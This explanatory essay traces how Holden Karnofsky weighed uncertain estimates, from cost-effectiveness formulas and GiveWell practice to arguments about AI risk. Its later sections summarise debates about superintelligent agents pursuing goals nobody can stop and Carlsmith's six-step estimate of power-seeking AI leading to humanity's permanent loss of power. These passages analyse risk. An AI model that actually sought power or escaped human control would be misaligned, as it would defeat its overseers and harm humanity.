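An action can have a high expected value even when the estimate of its value carries no information, if the prior has fat tails, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Extreme values add little to the expected value if the chance of an action being worth at least x falls in proportion to 1/x², but they dominate it if that chance falls in proportion to 1/√x. Karnofsky's conclusion needs a prior with thinner tails, such as the 1/x² one, and his formula cannot establish that the world fits such a prior.

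He gave a further answer in 2014, explaining that his prior was about expected values, not outcomes. If a naive investor makes 100 investments, several may bring enormous gains even though each had a negative expected value when he made it. Similarly, a few charities may achieve extraordinary things that no one had good reason to expect. This explains lucky successes but not vaccines, which donors can know to be unusually cost-effective before they give.

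### Combining several models

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, the technical supplement to the essay, extended the approach to many perspectives at once. Each perspective, or model, i gives an expected value e_i for an action. Its uncertainty u_i is the standard deviation of the answers the model might give after someone corrected its mistakes and added whatever it was missing. If the errors are normal and uncorrelated, the combined expected value is

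Σ(e_i/u_i²) / Σ(1/u_i²).

Karnofsky compares two bets that each have an expected value of $50. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a little-known business goes public, which the investor guesses has a 50% chance of happening. The investor's poor record provides a second perspective on both bets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the record implies an average loss of $20, with an uncertainty of $20. Combining this with the coin calculation, which has an uncertainty of $1, still gives a value of almost $50. Combining it with the business calculation, which has an uncertainty of $50, gives a loss of about $10. The investor should therefore take the coin bet and decline the other, even though the original calculations gave both bets the same value.

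The formula also lets Karnofsky handle Pascal's mugging without declaring the threat almost impossible. He wanted to be someone who would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse to pay a stranger who merely claimed to offer that chance. He objected to a common line of thought in which people feel too unsure to assign a probability below one in a million, multiply one in a million by 10^50 lives, and go from being confused to being certain that the action is overwhelmingly valuable.

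But the formula limits an uncertain model only if its uncertainty grows fast enough with its estimate. Suppose one model gives 0 with an uncertainty of 1, and another gives 10^50 with an uncertainty of 1,000. The weight on the second model is only about one in a million, yet the combined value is about 10^44. To prevent this, someone has to judge that the uncertainty in the 10^50 estimate is also astronomically large. That judgment is usually sensible, but it comes from outside the formula.

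### Alice's investment

To avoid relying on bell curves, Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, imagines that Alice's friend Bob asks her to put $1,000 into his startup. Bob plans to build a new operating system for smartphones and values his company at $100,000. Alice considers what her stake might be worth in five years from three perspectives:

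- If the startup succeeds, it could be worth $20 billion. Alice guesses that the chance is 1 in 10,000, which makes her stake worth $20,000. She is so unsure of this that anything from $20 to $20 million seems plausible.
- Investors like Alice have earned modest returns on average, which implies about $1,454. She thinks this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.
- Two friends who know about the startup are pessimistic, which implies about $500, again give or take a factor of ten.

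Jacob Steinhardt designed the three probability distributions and combined them by taking their geometric mean. He multiplied the three densities at each possible value, took the cube root, and rescaled the results so that the probabilities summed to one. The combined distribution has a median of $960, so Alice is slightly more likely than not to lose money if she invests.

He then changed the success story in two ways. In one version, it implies $10^50, with enough added uncertainty to keep the density at $20 the same. In the other, Alice becomes 80% sure that a corrected version would still imply at least $10,000. Karnofsky first published only the medians and added the means later in the comments on the GiveWell essay.

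| Success story | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| As Alice first tells it | $960 | $5,289 |
| Implies $10^50, with far more uncertainty | $896 | $5,310 |
| Made robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Making the claim absurdly large barely changes the median or the mean, while making it robust raises both considerably. Cotton-Barratt had objected that Karnofsky presented medians as if they were expected values. Karnofsky added a disclaimer in July 2014, explaining that very fat tails made the means unrealistically high. After seeing the means, Cotton-Barratt wrote that the wildly optimistic version had lowered the median but more than doubled the mean. He seems to have paired the figures with the wrong versions. The mean more than doubles in the robust version, which Karnofsky had listed first, and rises by only 0.4% in the wildly optimistic one.

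His objection to the medians still matters for the decision. Alice should keep her $1,000 in the first two versions if she goes by the median, but she should invest in all three if she goes by the mean, which is what expected value refers to. Wiblin's conjecture that cluster thinking helps the median result and hurts the average would apply here if Alice went by the medians. The example supports Karnofsky's claim that robustness can matter more than size, but it does not show that an expected-value maximizer would turn Bob down.

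### When the models disagree

Cotton-Barratt also questioned the geometric mean. Karnofsky had written that an extremely uncertain model has almost no effect when combined with another. That is true if one multiplies the densities. But the geometric mean of a nearly flat density and a second density is roughly the square root of the second, which gives a fatter tail than the second density had and can give a much higher mean. Steinhardt conceded the point and said that they had originally multiplied the densities and forgotten to revise the text when they changed methods. The figures for Alice fit this analysis. When the success story implies $10^50, it is almost uninformative, yet the combined mean of $5,310 is more than twice the mean of either remaining perspective.

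Nick Beckstead tested the supplement's main formula on two confident models with very different estimates. One gives a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula yields about 1,089. Beckstead thought the high estimate should dominate, because if that model is right, the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. He would instead weight each estimate by the probability that its model is correct, which gives 5,500 if the two models are equally likely.

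Karnofsky defended 1,089 by arguing that the low estimate is much more certain. He added that the case is strange because the two distributions hardly overlap, and that perspectives are usually complementary ways of looking at a problem, not rival theories of which only one can be true. That description fits a track record and a cost estimate. In Beckstead's case, though, 1,089 is about nine standard deviations from the low estimate and 89 from the high one, so it is practically impossible under either model. The formula also gives the combined value an uncertainty of just under 10, smaller than either model's. A conflict this large between the models should make one less confident, and Cotton-Barratt drew the natural conclusion that one of them must be badly wrong.

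Adding near-copies of a model causes trouble too. If one model gives 100 and another gives 0, with equal uncertainty, the formula gives 50. If someone adds a slight variation of the optimistic model that also gives 100, the answer rises to 67, although nobody has learned much. Colin Rust, another commenter, offered a version that allows for correlated errors:

Σ_ij(W_ij e_j) / Σ_ij(W_ij),

where W is the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table showing how much the models' errors vary together. If the optimistic model and its variation have a correlation of 0.9, Rust's formula gives about 51.

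Rust also pointed out that Karnofsky's weights do not depend on bell curves. They give the weighted average with the smallest possible variance as long as the models are uncorrelated and have finite variances. This is a stronger justification for the formula than Karnofsky had claimed. It does not apply to Alice's case, because the distributions specified for investors like her and for her friends' opinions have such fat tails that their variances are infinite.

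### The optimizer's curse

Another statistical argument for distrusting uncertain estimates applies when people rank many options. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the top option probably ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this tendency the optimizer's curse in 2006.

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated the curse with 30 imaginary charitable programs. The number of lives each saved per million dollars came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the median overestimate for the top-ranked program was about 50 lives, or roughly 25%. The top-ranked program was still the best slightly more than half the time.

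The curse was worse when titotal made 15 of the programs speculative, giving their estimates errors four times as large but leaving their true effects no different. Picking the highest estimate then meant choosing a speculative program 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Choosing the well-studied program with the highest estimate instead saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

To correct the estimates, titotal multiplied each by 1/(1+r²), where r is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true effects. This is Amodei's adjustment with a prior mean of zero. The factor was 0.8 for well-studied programs and 0.2 for speculative ones. After the correction, a well-studied program had the highest estimate 90% of the time, and choosing the program with the highest corrected estimate saved more lives than any of the other methods.

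The simulation supports discounting uncertain estimates, but the discount is proportional. A speculative estimate of 1,000 lives becomes 200, and one of 10,000 becomes 2,000, so a speculative program can still rank first if its estimate is large enough. A sequence thinker could apply the same factor. The factor also depends on assuming that the true effects of speculative programs vary no more than those of well-studied ones. If their true effects were also four times as spread out, they would get the same factor as well-studied programs, 0.8. A commenter on *how much do you believe your results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that normally distributed errors hardly matter if the true effects have fat tails, because the best program may be ten standard deviations above the average.

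In the simulation, titotal knew both spreads. Real donors never observe true effects directly, and the programs with good data on results are mostly those whose estimates were already fairly certain. Errors in the estimates for similar programs may be correlated, which weakens the curse, and further research on the leading candidates may already have removed some of it. A correction based on poor guesses about the spreads could make the ranking worse.

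Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution straightforward in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Christian Smith, who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, disagreed in the 2019 Coverage Critic essay *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He argued that donors rarely have the data to construct a prior, so the solution replaces one hard problem with another. The choice of prior can greatly change the result. In the comments on the 2011 GiveWell post, David Barry took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it was in the top 5% for charities of its kind. The typical charity of that kind would save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% spanned four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they spanned only one.

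Karnofsky had proposed relying on an intuitive prior, because writing it down would leave out much of what he knew. Smith replied that anyone who really has a prior can describe it, however poorly justified, and do the calculation. He thought Karnofsky was describing sensible judgment under uncertainty, and that calling it Bayesian made it sound more rigorous than it was. Smith still recommended evaluating an opportunity with several models, so he accepted much of cluster thinking but not its mathematical defense. Amodei said he meant the formula to show why rough estimates mislead, and doubted that anyone could use it for precise corrections.

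Smith's doubt applies even more strongly to the outside views in the 2014 essay. To use "this plan is strange" in Karnofsky's formula, one must give it an expected value and a standard deviation in the same units as the cost-effectiveness estimate, such as lives saved per dollar. Karnofsky assumes that perspectives like this one imply fairly ordinary values with moderate uncertainty, and the formula then favors ordinary behavior. But the formula merges the numbers from every perspective into one expected value, and a sequence thinker could accept every step. The mathematics therefore supports discounting unreliable estimates and looking for independent evidence but, like the argument from forecasting, does not show that one should combine recommendations instead of values.

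## How did the idea bear on charity choices and on arguments about AI risk?

GiveWell discounts doubtful numbers inside its models and weighs each model's result against other considerations, as it explained in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* in December 2023. Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, had urged GiveWell to put a probability distribution on every input and rank programs by a low percentile of the result, such as the 20th. GiveWell declined because it had already discounted most inputs, and a second discount would count the same doubt twice.

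One trial found that treating children for worms raised their annual income as adults by 10%. GiveWell's researchers discounted that effect by 87%, to 1.3%, because nobody had replicated the result and it seemed too large given the modest effects on schooling. A sequence thinker could apply the same discount. GiveWell admits that the discount may be too big or too small, because nobody can observe the true effect.

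GiveWell uses cluster thinking when it decides on a grant. Its staff ask whether experts they trust are excited about the program, whether the explanation of how it works is convincing, and whether the charity has a good track record. They do not always convert the answers into the units of the cost-effectiveness model. On its 2023 page, GiveWell endorses the arguments of the 2014 essay and adds that neither cautious inputs nor a simulation can make up for a benefit the modeler left out. Cost-effectiveness is still the most important perspective, but GiveWell concedes that it has no fully formed view of how to apply the outside factors consistently, so its staff judge in each case how much to limit the model's weight.

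If GiveWell's staff do not believe a model that rates one program twice as cost-effective as another, they look for the inputs responsible and revise any that seem implausible. This can catch mistakes. For example, to allow for insecticide resistance, GiveWell's model had cut its estimate of the benefit of bednets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria, and its researchers traced the gap to noisy tests on mosquitoes. But once staff have revised a model to fit their intuition, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that either is right.

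GiveWell's charity comparisons rarely involve enormous numbers. Its illustrative estimate for bednets in Uganda was 18 times the value of giving cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times. Limiting the weight given to uncertain arguments matters much more when the stakes could include everyone who will ever live.

### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky first heard such an argument in 2007 from supporters of the Singularity Institute. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

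Karnofsky gave his full reasons in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. As he understood the institute's argument, someone might build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. The computer would pursue whatever goal its design implied, and nobody could stop it. Its designers would therefore need a theory of how to give it a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want.

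Karnofsky thought this theory would probably fail when it was needed. He put the chance of disaster at over 90%, even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the design, because nobody could have tested it first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out the plan it had scored highest.

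His third objection was that the scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears." The theory would matter only if AI arrived in a sudden jump, before more specialized programs had changed the world beyond recognition. It would also matter only if making a machine intelligent was a separate task from making it helpful, whereas programmers judged Apple's assistant Siri largely by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. This objection applies the worry about a missing or badly estimated step to a particular organization.

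Karnofsky also objected that the institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures rejected it too. His case against the institute thus drew on several perspectives, much like the cluster thinking he described two years later. He still considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause.

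The institute replied that its case required fewer specific assumptions than Karnofsky supposed. It argued that machines would eventually perform most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds that they did. None of this required a sudden jump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered the remaining technical objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. The institute held that tools had hidden dangers, and that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent.

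Karnofsky responded that dropping assumptions makes a scenario more probable but also weakens the link between the scenario and any one organization's work. If the institute's mission was to reduce AI risk in general, donors needed stronger evidence that this particular team was exceptional.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In a January 2014 conversation about existential risk with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment. The curve was flat for most of history and rose steeply after the Industrial Revolution. He agreed to assume that the far future might be worth an enormous number of lives, although he called the number guesswork. He argued that if reaching the stars depends on the curve continuing to rise, any catastrophe that interrupts it seriously threatens the future, even if it could not kill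 everyone.

Yudkowsky answered that an event with a 90% chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the probability estimates were too rough to distinguish most catastrophes so sharply. Yudkowsky expected the outcome to depend on something unlike present trends, such as AI that improves itself. Accepting the enormous number had not settled what to work on, because it multiplied the value of every way of protecting the future.

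In June 2014, the technical supplement to the essay corrected the impression that Karnofsky's method ruled out work against extinction. He wrote that the method could not by itself determine where to donate. He believed in taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, which favored work against extinction even without a precise estimate. He also thought a donor who knew the people and the issues well could reasonably support a project with a very small chance of success. At MIRI's request, he added that MIRI believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

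Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) is the fullest record of what changed. He considered the most important change to be in how he interpreted the experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that experts on the institute's claims must exist, and that they had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, without having concrete reasons to dismiss it.

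The reception of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then tested the assumption. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release in 2014 and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew much favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with human ones was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. By early 2015, after a conference on the subject, he had concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist and that no established field had the relevant expertise.

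Little of this came from a better chain of argument. Karnofsky thought the book's message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. Some steps in the argument did become stronger. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a reward, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also changed his mind about how soon the most powerful systems might arrive. But the biggest change was that he stopped counting the experts' silence as evidence against the argument.

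This case is awkward for cluster thinking, which treats expert opinion as one of the more reliable perspectives. Karnofsky had given weight to expert opinion on a question most of the experts had not formed a view about. The method did allow him to correct the mistake by investigating, but that took years. He concluded that he should be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as a sign that an argument is wrong, and more willing to spend time on important ideas that sound "wacky." He remained unwilling to bet on ideas he had not investigated thoroughly.

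For years, Karnofsky had thought that Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters. He came to see that key MIRI staff generally argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, and he cited the January 2014 conversation as one that had changed his view. Such arguments can still be highly uncertain, but they are not Pascal's mugging.

### Making AI risk a priority

In 2016, Open Philanthropy decided to give AI risk more senior staff time than any other cause. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness," and at 1% or more "with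 high robustness."

Giving two figures let him say how low the probability might fall if he learned more. The rest of the central argument was sequence thinking. He said Open Philanthropy was using an expected-value framework, and that the stakes more than made up for there being only a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years. He thought a catastrophic accident might be likely enough to matter a great deal, though he did not think it was very likely. The plans were more cautious than the argument. They favored research that could be useful in many scenarios, and Open Philanthropy would review its progress after about a year.

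Karnofsky also looked for outside support. His team requested 35 conversations with AI researchers, seeking out skeptics in particular, and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The team met fewer strong skeptics than it had expected, although a few high-profile researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the subject. Karnofsky treated the conversations as slightly encouraging, which seems right, since neither silence nor polite agreement from people who have not studied a question is strong evidence about it.

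Karnofsky's closest advisers had studied AI risk, but they were not independent of one another. Daniel Dewey, who worked on it for Open Philanthropy, had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and been a MIRI research associate. Nick Beckstead, who shared a house with Karnofsky, had also worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky now had better-informed support, but much of it came from the community that had first brought him the argument, and he named the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations.

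Karnofsky justified the decision by "hits-based giving," Open Philanthropy's policy of accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, rather than as an application of the 2014 essay. The plan does resemble his rule for betting on novel ideas, since it would build up a field of researchers who could test and improve the original worries. The Open Philanthropy account of his changing views includes the essay among the posts he wrote with the early effective altruists in mind. He thought they accepted extraordinary claims too easily, though he later came to share their priorities.

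### Dividing money among worldviews

In a December 2016 post, Karnofsky defended worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. One worldview may give great weight to future generations, another to animals, and another to people alive today. A funder who does this can take AI risk seriously without giving it the whole budget. His 2014 essay had already defended supporting causes that rest on contradictory assumptions, and in the later post he turned this into a policy for dividing money.

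The policy differs from sandboxing a single argument because a large but uncertain estimate can still determine the choice of grant within the share set aside for the long-term future. The estimate cannot justify moving money out of the share for animals.

Part of the case rests on diminishing returns, since the first million dollars spent on a neglected cause usually achieves more than the hundredth. Suppose the good done in each cause grows with the square root of the money spent. If one cause is twice as valuable as another at the same level of spending, a funder maximizing expected value should split the budget 80 to 20. If it is 100 times as valuable, the weaker cause should get only 0.01%. Diminishing returns therefore justify a balanced portfolio when the causes are close in value, but not when one worldview implies that its preferred cause is far better. Giving the others a substantial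 share then requires a further reason, such as doubt about whether the worldviews' values can be compared at all, or a limit like the one in the essay.

The idea remains in use. Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote in a February 2026 comment that he still finds worldview diversification attractive.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

Open Philanthropy also produced a clear example of the kind of long argument the essay warned about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

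| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI agents that plan strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
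| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader can see which claim lowers the total most and argue about it, which is the advantage Karnofsky saw in sequence thinking. But the total is sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five estimates raises it from about 5% to 12%. Carlsmith's own estimate at least doubled in about a year, to more than 10% in 2022, so it is not very robust. Both of his estimates are still far too high for the argument to count as Pascal's mugging.

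Yudkowsky had already named one way such calculations can make an event look too unlikely, the "multiple-stage fallacy." People list many stages, hesitate to give any of them a probability near 100%, and multiply the probabilities. They may also forget that reaching a late stage would be evidence about the stages that remain, or leave out other routes to the same result. A well-known example comes from Nate Silver, the forecaster whose fox-like caution Karnofsky had praised. In 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about an even chance at each, which implied an overall chance of around 2%. Trump won the nomination. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who had survived the first few stages was clearly stronger than Silver had assumed at the start.

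Carlsmith made his estimates explicitly conditional, so he avoided the simplest version of the mistake. It is still hard to judge whether people could regain control in a world where AI agents had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Such damage would suggest that the agents were powerful, but it would also alarm governments. His total also covers only one route to catastrophe, and excludes others such as deliberate misuse of AI.

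Karnofsky warned about overlooked conditions, which make a probability estimate too high, and Yudkowsky warned about overlooked routes, which make it too low. Counting the steps in an argument does not show which error is larger. The institute had made a version of Yudkowsky's point in 2012, when it argued that several different futures would lead to the danger it feared.

The same problem arises in AI policy. A LessWrong post by Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, led to an exchange about whether a partial policy win matters if a harder one fails. In that exchange, DiGiovanni replied that a sequence thinker can include the ways in which a modest win helps by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requiring AI companies to report accidents would prevent a disaster if governments also agreed to restrict dangerous systems, and that the chance of such an agreement is 5%. A model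 that includes only this route gives the law a 5% chance of preventing the disaster. If the law also has a 10% chance of preventing it without the agreement, the total rises to 14.5%.

A cluster thinker might support the law without estimating either number, because accident reporting has helped in other industries and experts favor it. This protects against having overlooked the second route, but it helps little in choosing between the law and a campaign for the harder agreement, because that choice depends on how much each would reduce the risk and what each would cost.
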